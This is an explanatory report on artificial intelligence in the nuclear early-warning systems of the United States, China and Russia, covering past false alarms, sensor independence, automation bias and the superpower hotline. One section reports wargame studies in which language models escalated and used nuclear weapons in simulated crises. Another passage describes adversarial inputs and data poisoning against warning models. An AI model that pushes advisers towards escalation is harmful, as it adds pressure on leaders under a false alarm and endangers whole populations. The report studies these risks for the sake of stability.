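# Confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear early warning: the United States, China and Russia

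## How nuclear early warning works and where AI is entering it

Nuclear early warning systems rely on satellites, radars, computers and military staff to detect a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight and report it to the people who decide on a response. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such systems during the Cold War. Russia inherited most of the Soviet system, and China is now building its own. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger apparatus through which a national leader receives the warning, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order.

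A missile fired from one continent at another lands about half an hour later, so warning and any response must fit within that time. If the warning system misses an attack, a country's leaders may be dead before they can act. If it reports an attack that is not happening, they may start the war their weapons are meant to prevent. Since 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line, rival governments have tried to make war by mistake less likely by exchanging information and agreeing on rules of conduct. These arrangements, usually called confidence-building measures, date from a time when the computers in the warning chain followed rules that engineers had written in advance. The United States, China and Russia are now bringing artificial intelligence into that chain, at different speeds and with very different degrees of openness.

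### From launch to leader

The American system is the best documented of the three. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows a hypothetical Russian attack through it, from the first signals to the launch order.

The engines of an intercontinental missile burn for three to five minutes, and their exhaust is bright in the infrared. American infrared satellites, successors to a series that began flying in 1970, normally detect the plume within a minute or so of ignition. Computers use the plume's track to estimate the type of missile and roughly where it is heading. The plume vanishes when the engines cut out, and radar then has to provide the remaining tracking data.

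Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and England cover the shortest routes from Russia, which cross the Arctic. Radars on Cape Cod and in California scan the oceans for missiles launched from submarines. A radar cannot detect anything below its horizon, so a missile launched from the Russian interior comes into range only after several minutes. The radars then track the separate objects and predict where each will land. Coverage is uneven. Hays points out that the United States has closed the south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and that in 2021 China tested a glide vehicle on a partial orbit, a kind of weapon that could arrive from the south.

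Satellite and radar reports go to the warning centre of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado. Staff there judge whether the reports describe a real attack, and their judgement informs a series of secure conference calls. On the first call, participants compare the data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. The last conference is for overseeing the sending of orders. During the Cold War the United States kept the command that assessed an attack separate from the command that would respond to it, to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

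In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use. A military aide stays close by with a case that holds the war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks an option. The Pentagon's command centre then sends the order in a short encrypted message to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Only the bombers can be recalled after launch.

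Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and for missiles from submarines at only minutes. The US government keeps the timing of each step secret, but the flight times allow a rough estimate. For a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight, satellites detect the launch in the first minute or two, NORAD can offer a first assessment by about minute 5, and radar confirmation arrives between minutes 10 and 15. For American land-based missiles to leave their silos before warheads hit them, the order has to go out by about minute 25. That leaves the president perhaps ten minutes, including the briefing.

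A submarine that fires from one or two thousand kilometres off the coast cuts the missile's flight to about 10 to 15 minutes. Satellite detection takes as long as before, and radar confirmation comes around the fifth minute at best. That leaves a few minutes for the decision, or none if Washington is the first target. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide.

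### Two kinds of error and the two-sensor rule

An early-warning system can raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or fail to raise one when there is (a false negative). Any single sensor set to react to fainter signals will miss fewer launches but raise more false alarms over sunlight on clouds, space debris or a burning gas pipeline.

Warning staff avoid part of this dilemma through independent confirmation, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physical principles must agree before anyone believes a warning. Specialists call it dual phenomenology, although Hays found that the phrase does not appear in unclassified US government documents. The Pentagon spelled out the requirement after two false warnings, one caused by a training tape in 1979 and the other by a faulty computer chip in 1980.

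Some invented numbers show why the rule is so powerful. Suppose a satellite system and a radar network each raise a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Either of them alone would then do so about every six weeks. Both would do so in the same hour about once in a million hours, or once in 114 years. The price is a higher chance of a miss. If each has a 95 per cent chance of picking up a given launch, both will pick it up only about 90 per cent of the time. (A large attack is far easier to detect than a single missile, so the price is lower in the case that planners fear most.)

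The calculation holds only if the sensors err for unrelated reasons. Two sensors that feed the same faulty computer are not independent, and the errors of 1979 and 1980 both arose in the computers. Software that merges the data streams before a human has looked at them separately could recreate the problem.

### What a leader can do with a warning

Launch on warning is a posture in which leaders may order retaliation after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. It allows a state to launch its silo-based missiles, whose positions every rival knows, before the enemy can destroy them. The posture is dangerous because leaders must rely on sensor data alone, before anything has exploded. A state can also wait for the first detonations, which Hays calls launch under attack, or ride out the whole strike and retaliate with its remaining weapons.

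A state can realistically ride out an attack only if it has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. Submarines at sea contribute most to this capability because they are very hard to find. The more confident a government is that its forces will survive, the less it needs to act on a warning that might be wrong. A government that fears for its silos and leadership has more incentive to launch quickly, and better warning technology can make doing so look more practical.

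The United States does not say which course it would take. Its plans include elements of all three, and it considers the uncertainty part of deterrence. Russia and China have each said more about the role of warning in their plans, though in general terms.

### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Confidence-building measures deal with information and behaviour and leave arsenals as they are, whereas arms control limits the weapons themselves. The SALT agreements of 1972, an example of arms control, froze the number of missile launchers, and each side checked the other with its own satellites. The direct line of 1963, a confidence-building measure, lets leaders ask each other what is going on. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, agreed in 1987, are paired offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange notices, including those of missile launches, so that a test is not mistaken for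 an attack. Most confidence-building measures are political promises without enforcement, although a few are binding agreements.

Confidence-building measures do not require anyone to give up a weapon, so rivals can sometimes agree on them while relations are bad. Rivals can also neglect them with little consequence, and by Hays's account many had withered by the 2000s. The measures matter more now because New START, the last treaty that capped US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes decades of arms control agreements as having collapsed. AI is a further reason for interest in these looser measures, because satellites can count silos but cannot count or inspect the software in a command post.

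### Older automation and machine learning

Computers have filtered warning data from the start, and much of the confusion about "AI in nuclear command" comes from lumping seventy years of software together. In the 1950s the American SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data and track aircraft. The first missile-warning radars needed automatic signal processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered returns. By the 1970s satellites relied on automatically recognising infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from background.

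All of this software is rule-based. Engineers define in advance what counts as a launch, for example a heat source that exceeds a set brightness, lasts for a set time and moves in a particular way. The same input always gives the same output. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) counts such programs as a form of AI and reports that missile warning still relies on them to identify a launch and its trajectory, after which human operators validate the result. Nuclear planners have favoured rule-based programs because an inspector can trace how they reach an answer.

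In machine learning, developers give a program many labelled examples, and the program adjusts its internal settings until it sorts them correctly. It can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it is harder to inspect than a program with hand-written rules, and its answers are least dependable on inputs unlike its examples. Developers have no examples from real nuclear attacks, so they have to use missile tests and simulations.

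The three governments and their contractors have disclosed some newer AI that is in service and some that exists only as research, contracts or plans. Much of what analysts write is inference that a military is probably using the technology because it exists and the need is obvious. The American public record is by far the longest, but this reflects American openness and is little evidence of who has gone furthest.

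### The United States

The best public example of newer software already in use is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool in service by 2021. Data from different sensor networks used to stay in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner report that Pathfinder combines feeds from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture so that operators can assess threats faster. They list it among the tools that support early warning. People still have to interpret the picture and judge whether an attack is under way.

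Other projects target false alarms more directly. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The software is meant to remove false missile tracks before they take up an operator's attention. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Agahi also describes two proposed uses: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with a library of known signatures, and monitoring the sensors for readings that suggest a malfunction. Monitoring the sensors seems the more modest use and perhaps the more valuable, because many past alarms began with faulty equipment.

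The pressure for such software comes largely from the modernisation of the sensors. The United States is moving from a few large warning satellites, which a former STRATCOM commander called "big, fat, juicy targets", to many more satellites in several orbits, with a new ground system called FORGE to process their data. More sensors make the network harder to destroy, but they also produce more data than people can review in the time available. Hays points out that the existing infrared satellites have passed a strict nuclear certification, so a report from them alone might be enough to wake the president, but many of the new sensors will not have passed it. A person or a program will have to decide how much weight to give their data.

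The Pentagon's plans for merging data go well beyond Pathfinder. In its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* call, which has a reply deadline of 24 September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asks companies for software that combines satellite imagery, live video, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one account of space and missile threats. New data should reach the operator's screen within five seconds, and ideally within two. Each alert is to carry a confidence score, and the software must show where its data came from. The call also asks for direct links to other machines to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows", and it allows alerts to go to an analyst, a human supervisor or an automated process.

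Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the project's aim as cutting through the confusion of missile defence. Agahi treats the same project as part of nuclear early warning. That is a reasonable inference, because missile defence and early warning use many of the same radars and satellites, but the call is for a prototype and concerns missile threats in general.

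STRATCOM's language on AI has changed. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for data scientists and said there was an opportunity to bring these tools into the architecture of nuclear systems. He also promised that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's decision.

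Analysts disagree about how much integration has followed. Mishra and Reiner saw it "gaining momentum" in September 2025. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems continued. Hays adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp's judgement is more recent and probably the better guide to priorities. But it leaves open what is happening upstream in sensor and tracking software, where new tools can arrive as routine upgrades without anyone making a decision about nuclear AI.

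### Russia

Russia publishes much less, and nearly everything it has confirmed is automation of the older kind. Its warning network has the same two layers as the American one, satellites and ground radars. The last Soviet-designed warning satellites failed in 2014 and early 2015, and Russia depended on radar alone for most of 2015. In November 2015 it began launching a new series, Tundra, and by the end of 2022 it had put six into orbit. A ring of prefabricated Voronezh radars has replaced most of the Soviet radar stations. Warnings go to the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, each of whom has a portable terminal for the nuclear command network.

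Russian doctrine explicitly relies on early warning. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described the country's concept as a reciprocal counter-strike, launched once the warning system has established that missiles are heading for Russian territory. The official principles on nuclear deterrence that he signed in 2020 list reliable information about such a launch as one condition for nuclear use. A revision in November 2024 extended this to massed launches of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones that cross the border. The warning system therefore has to classify more kinds of objects correctly, including drones, which are much harder to classify than ballistic missiles.

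Russia's most famous automated system is Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it works. The high command switches the system on in a crisis. Sensors then check for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system tests whether its links to the General Staff still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, authority passes to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire command rockets that fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

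Perimeter is accurately called "semi-automatic" because Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but kept the crew. It is not an early-warning system in the ordinary sense, since it responds to explosions that have already happened. Its defenders argue that it makes a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation is assured can wait to see whether an alarm is real. The argument has some force, but it holds only if the sensors work and the crew carries out its role, and outsiders can't check either.

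General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in December 2011 that Perimeter existed, was on combat duty, and could pass launch orders when no other route to the launchers remained. His description fits the 1980s design, and he did not mention machine learning. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said that Russia had improved the system but did not explain how. The Defence Ministry created a department for AI in 2022. One can infer from this that Russian engineers are trying machine learning on radar and satellite data, because they have to process large volumes of signals, as their American counterparts do. No public evidence shows such software in the operational warning chain, and claims that Perimeter now "runs on AI" go well beyond the documented evidence.

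### China

For decades China had no satellite warning system and little need for one. Its policy was, and officially remains, never to use nuclear weapons first, and it relied on a small force hidden well enough to strike back after an attack. That is now changing. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a layered network of warning satellites and several kinds of radar, including some for low-flying cruise missiles, though much of the detail comes from analysts outside China. Authority over nuclear weapons rests with the Central Military Commission, the top military body under Xi Jinping. In a nuclear campaign its orders would probably go straight to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands, which would save time.

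In October 2019 Putin announced that Russia was helping China with a missile-attack warning system, and said that only Russia and the United States had one at the time. Russian press reports mentioned a software contract worth about $60 million with the Moscow firm Vympel, a developer of Russia's own system. Neither government has published the terms. The software matters because it covers the part of the system that turns sensor readings into a warning. No public evidence shows whether the Chinese network uses Russian code today, or whether any of that code involves machine learning.

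The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, gives the most specific account of how China's early warning system performs. It states that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that a warning can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars could then probably confirm the warning in time for Chinese leaders to launch before the first warhead lands. The Pentagon calls this posture "early warning counterstrike" and links it to the three fields with some 300 missile silos that China has dug since about 2020. As a rival's defence department, the Pentagon has reasons to stress the threat, but the silos are visible in commercial satellite images, and missiles in fixed silos gain the most from launch on warning.

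China's own statements suggest the same, in milder terms. A State Council white paper from November 2025 describes a "lean and effective" nuclear force with capabilities in strategic early warning and "rapid response", and repeats the pledge of no first use. Chinese officials can argue that these capabilities are compatible with the pledge, because a launch on warning would answer an attack already in progress. But that reasoning fails if the warning is false, because China would then have struck first without knowing it.

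China's work on AI for early warning is best documented at the research stage. Saalman reports that the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a large state missile maker, began work as early as 2015 on using deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) to detect and recognise targets and to combine data from several radars. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight, so the simple calculations that work for ballistic missiles fail. Both projects would be directly useful for warning, but any claim that either has entered service is an inference.

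In 2020 a unit of the People's Liberation Army bought an AI platform for "threat sensing and early warning", but it was meant for cyberattacks, not nuclear attacks. Chinese specialists are divided about using AI in nuclear early warning. According to a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, better reconnaissance could give leaders who distrust each other more credible information, but AI might also help an enemy find mobile launchers, which would push governments towards launching early. In a 2022 article, an academic at Dalian Maritime University predicted that AI would make early warning more reliable and misjudgement rarer. A former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance worried that leaders in an emergency would have no way to know whether to believe an opaque system.

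### The three systems side by side

The entries under "Inferred" are plausible, and no government has confirmed them.

| Country | In service | In development or planned | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Infrared satellites and radars with rule-based launch detection; Pathfinder data fusion at NORAD | Machine learning to remove false missile tracks; the FORGE ground system; software to fuse sensor data with intelligence reports | Use of the new fusion tools in the judgement that a nuclear attack is under way |
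| Russia | Tundra satellites and Voronezh radars with automated processing; the semi-automatic Perimeter system | Unspecified improvements to Perimeter; a Defence Ministry department for AI | Machine learning on radar and satellite data |
| China | Infrared satellites and large radars, with some Russian assistance | Deep learning to recognise targets across several radars; prediction of glide-vehicle flight paths | Use of this research, or of Russian warning software, in the operational network |

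## How false alarms arise and what AI changes

False alarms are a routine part of missile warning. After a run of them in 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 3,703 routine conference calls among American command posts between January 1979 and June 1980. Another 147 calls dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms reached the next level, the threat assessment conference, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The missile attack conference, the highest level, had never met.

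Two of the four alarms began with real objects: a falling rocket body that crossed a coastal radar's field of view, and one missile that seemed to take an unusual path during a Soviet submarine exercise. The other two began in the warning system's computers.

### Exercise data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012)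 describes as a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

The data were convincing because they were designed to be. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators saw the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The pattern appeared at several command posts at once, so a single faulty screen could not explain it. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board.

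Warning staff caught the error by checking the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes of stray data and eight minutes before NORAD was confident that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the alarm at six minutes. (Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that the national security adviser was one minute from phoning the president when word came that the alarm was false. The Archive tied this story to the 1979 alarm, but a call at three in the morning fits June 1980 better, and the date remains uncertain.)

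The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that top American leaders had not known of the alarm particularly worried him. Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert. An unnamed official would not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

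### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 28 May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random. The first false numbers disappeared within seconds, and staff treated them as an anomaly and took no action.

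At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later many more. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

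Staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the episode lasted about 30 minutes, according to a declassified memo in the National Security Archive. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to close the matter. Under the conference procedure, an airborne command post in the Pacific began preparing for take-off, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

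Three days later engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault recurred. SAC's crews started their engines again. A software change meant to recognise a repeat did not immediately do so, and SAC took 17 minutes to stand down.

Until then, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. It added a display for that purpose and removed the missile counts from its test messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews. The senators concluded that the country had never been close to war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. The political scientist Scott Sagan has been less reassured. He thinks the same fault during a political crisis, or alongside a Soviet missile test, could have led officials to launch the bombers or do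 worse. In 1985 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that NORAD was still producing false events.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet Union's new infrared warning satellites. The system reported one launch from an American missile base and then four more. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the satellite's designers had not allowed for.

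Petrov reported a malfunction. Most of what outsiders know about that night comes from interviews he gave years later. He said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust such a new system. By his account, he decided within about five minutes. He told the BBC in 2013 that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure nothing was coming.

Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is probably too strong, because officers above Petrov would also have had to believe the warning, and the ground radars would have shown no missiles. But radar could not have contradicted the satellite until the time real missiles would have risen above the horizon, and by then the leadership would have had only a few minutes left.

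### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. It uses the chance of an attack before the alarm sounded (the prior, p), the chance that the sensor detects a real attack (d) and the chance that it raises an alarm when there is none (f):

chance of attack, given an alarm = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that staff make one assessment an hour and that the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 1,000,000. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours without an attack. In a billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean about a 1 per cent chance of attack, even though the sensor is very good.

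The table repeats the count for other cases. Where there are two sensors, it counts only the hours in which both raise an alarm.

| Illustrative case | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | about 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 990 | 10,000 | about 9% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 980 | 10 | about 99% |
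| Two sensors, 1 in 100 false alarms with a shared cause | 980 | 1,010 | about 49% |
| Two sensors, identical errors | 990 | 100,000 | about 1% |
| One sensor in a crisis (prior of 1 in 1,000) | 990,000 | 100,000 | about 91% |

Even if the detector were ten times better, ten of every eleven alarms would still be false. Adding a second sensor of ordinary quality lowers that share far more, provided that its errors have different causes from the first sensor's. Even a small overlap in those causes removes much of the benefit.

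In the crisis case, the sensor is as good as before, but leaders now expect an attack within about six weeks. This higher prior makes an alarm that deserved almost no belief in peacetime look 91 per cent likely to be real. If leaders overestimate the risk of attack, the 91 per cent is too high as well. The Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recount that its operators fed it selective data that confirmed their existing beliefs about American aggression, and that this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983.

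The details of an alarm also affect how likely it is to be real. Petrov thought a war was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, so the alarm was weaker evidence of an attack than the system's confidence rating suggested. The 1979 alarm showed 1,400 missiles, which was what planners expected in a real attack. Judged by content alone, it was much more persuasive than Petrov's.

### How fusing sensors can destroy independence

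Data fusion can also make two sensors less independent in ways less obvious than a shared bug. A program may learn to use one sensor's data to interpret another's. Once the satellites have reported a launch, it might classify faint radar returns as warheads when it would otherwise have discarded them as clutter. The radar would then appear to confirm the satellite report, although the program had counted the satellite evidence twice. Even separate models for satellite and radar data can share mistakes if their developers trained both on the same simulated attacks.

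With these illustrative numbers, a single fused system would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100 million hourly assessments, or one false alarm in some 11,000 years, to match two independent sensors. No operational trial could establish such a rate. Engineers could run millions of simulated hours, but the result would be only as accurate as the simulation.

Errors can also enter from outside the warning system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns that mistakes by models in intelligence or conventional systems could spread through the networks connected to nuclear command, and that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were seeing. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments that support nuclear options.

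Designers can keep much of the benefit by building a separate model for each type of sensor and showing operators the separate results before the combined one. In June 1980 the direct sensor feeds helped reveal the error, and a single confidence score would have hidden the disagreement.

### When people trust the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and labeled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and they could change their answer.

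People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time when they had the chance. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of switching was 19 per cent among those least familiar with the technology, 29 per cent among those in the middle and 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge leads to overconfidence. People also switched more often when the task was harder, and less often when they had done well in practice. When the researchers described the adviser as still in testing, people followed the AI more readily than the human.

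In these results, switching measures reliance on the advice, which is not an error when the advice is correct. Familiarity explained very little of who switched. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, whereas warning officers are trained and work with a crew. An older experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick is closer to the concern about a future Petrov. People who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

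Horowitz argues that the danger changes over the life of a technology. In an early period of hype, people overestimate the tool, and automation bias is at its worst. After disappointments, a "trust gap" opens in which the tool improves faster than its reputation, and users may ignore a correct indication that an alarm is false. With experience, trust comes to match performance. Throughout, the more confident a government is in its second-strike forces, the less reason it has to risk handing early-warning decisions to unproven software. This account usefully challenges the idea that AI must be either good or bad for stability, but Horowitz calls the pattern notional, and no one has measured it in a warning centre. Frequent updates could also keep returning operators to the beginning, because experience with one version is an uncertain guide to the next.

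Governments might also remove people from the chain to make their nuclear threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz asked two samples of the British public and 117 members of Parliament to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin threatened nuclear use and kept the decision himself. In another, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In the first public sample, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of accidental use by about 13. The members of Parliament did not find the automated threat more believable, but the share who would have defied it was about 9 percentage points lower. The study measures only how the targets of a threat react, but it suggests that the danger of a false alarm triggering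 a launch can make an automated system useful for coercion.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested whether language models give dangerous advice once a crisis has begun. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models, now long out of date, played the governments of eight invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

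Later work has shown that escalation depends heavily on the model and the set-up. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues published a benchmark of foreign policy decisions and found that seven models differed markedly in their readiness to escalate. The models also tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The same year, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reported in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's wargame design substantially reduced escalation.

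Newer models still escalate in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

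These games tested which moves models choose in a fictional scenario whose rules include nuclear options, not whether models can recognise a false warning. No government has said that it would give a model the role of choosing moves. The results are relevant to decision support after a warning, when a model might summarise the situation or rank the options for a tired adviser. An assistant that leans towards escalation would then add to the pressure that the alarm had already created.

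### Scarce data, spoofing and time

There are no real attacks to train on, so a warning model learns from simulations of what planners expect an attack to look like. The 1979 false alarm came from exercise data of the same kind, which a classifier trained this way might well have identified as a perfect match for an attack. Such a model is also weak on rare natural events that nobody thought to simulate, such as the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm.

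An adversary could exploit the model as well. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) describe inputs that make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and "data poisoning", tampering with the training data so that the model learns the wrong lesson. They knew of no complete remedy. An attacker might use such methods to hide a launch, and a third party might use them to fake one. Deepfakes of a rival leader's statements, which Shanahan expects in a crisis, would raise the prior expectation of an attack without affecting the sensors. An attack on a warning satellite or radar could both remove a source of confirmation and look like the opening of a war.

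People have limited time to correct any of this. The eight minutes NORAD took in 1979 would have used up most of a president's decision time in an attack by land-based missiles, and all of it in an attack from a nearby submarine. Operators under that pressure have less chance to check other evidence and more reason to accept whatever the screen shows. Horowitz adds that speed pushes people towards intuitive judgement rather than deliberation.

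### The case that AI reduces false alarms

The same history also suggests that AI could help catch false alarms. Staff exposed the June 1980 error by checking whether the sensors agreed with the display, whether the apparent attack followed a plausible sequence, and whether the command posts were seeing the same thing. Software can make such consistency checks in a fraction of a second, and NORAD's repairs included software that confirmed that each message matched the original data. More capable programs could look for faults that nobody had listed in advance. They would not need to decide whether an attack was under way, and staff could still consult the raw feeds.

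People are also a less dependable safeguard than the Petrov story suggests. On 6 June 1980 SAC's crews started their engines for the second time in four days, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Horowitz points out that tired or poorly trained people make fatal mistakes, and that algorithms might take over some of the work where those mistakes happen. Automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, as Horowitz and colleagues note, though mostly with older rule-based software in predictable conditions.

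AI could also give officials more time to question a warning, by recognising a launch sooner or sorting the data faster. Better detection would mean fewer missed attacks, which might make leaders less anxious about a surprise attack. Militaries also have strong reasons to be careful with AI, because they want their weapons to work and leaders do not want to lose control of them.

The case for AI is strongest for software that cleans up one sensor's data or watches for malfunctions, without merging evidence from different sensors. If both sensors in the example became ten times less prone to false alarms and stayed independent, the chance that a joint alarm was false would fall from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. The case is weaker for a system that produces a single combined assessment, and weakest where staff cuts follow. Horowitz thinks full automation of early warning is unlikely,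 but there is no operational record to test any of these expectations.

Through agreements, rival governments can lower each other's prior estimate of the chance of an attack by explaining what their forces are doing. They can lower the false-alarm rate by announcing launches that might look like attacks, such as that of the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. They can preserve the independence of their evidence by keeping its sources separate, or by giving each other access to another source. They can also leave time for a person to decide that the machine is wrong.

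## Direct lines between governments and notices of AI incidents

The simplest way for a government to find out whether a rival is attacking is to ask, but during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 Washington and Moscow had no quick way to do so. A long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost twelve hours to reach President Kennedy, and Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance of the final terms on Radio Moscow because that was faster than going through the embassies. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct line, which opened on 30 August.

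### A line made for text

The hotline linked teleprinters, not red telephones. An operator typed a message at one end, and the machine at the other end printed it. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The American terminal was in the Pentagon. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient's own staff translated the message, so any errors in translation would be theirs. The designers preferred text because leaders speaking through interpreters can mishear a tone or answer too quickly, while a written message leaves a record and gives advisers time to think. Each government delivered the encryption keys for its own messages through its embassy, and neither had to reveal its secret codes to the other. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages of literature.

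The cable was the weak point of the Washington–Moscow hotline. A bulldozer driver in Denmark and a farmer in Finland each cut it by accident. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. A 1984 agreement added fax machines for maps and photographs, and since 2008 the governments have exchanged written messages over a secure computer link.

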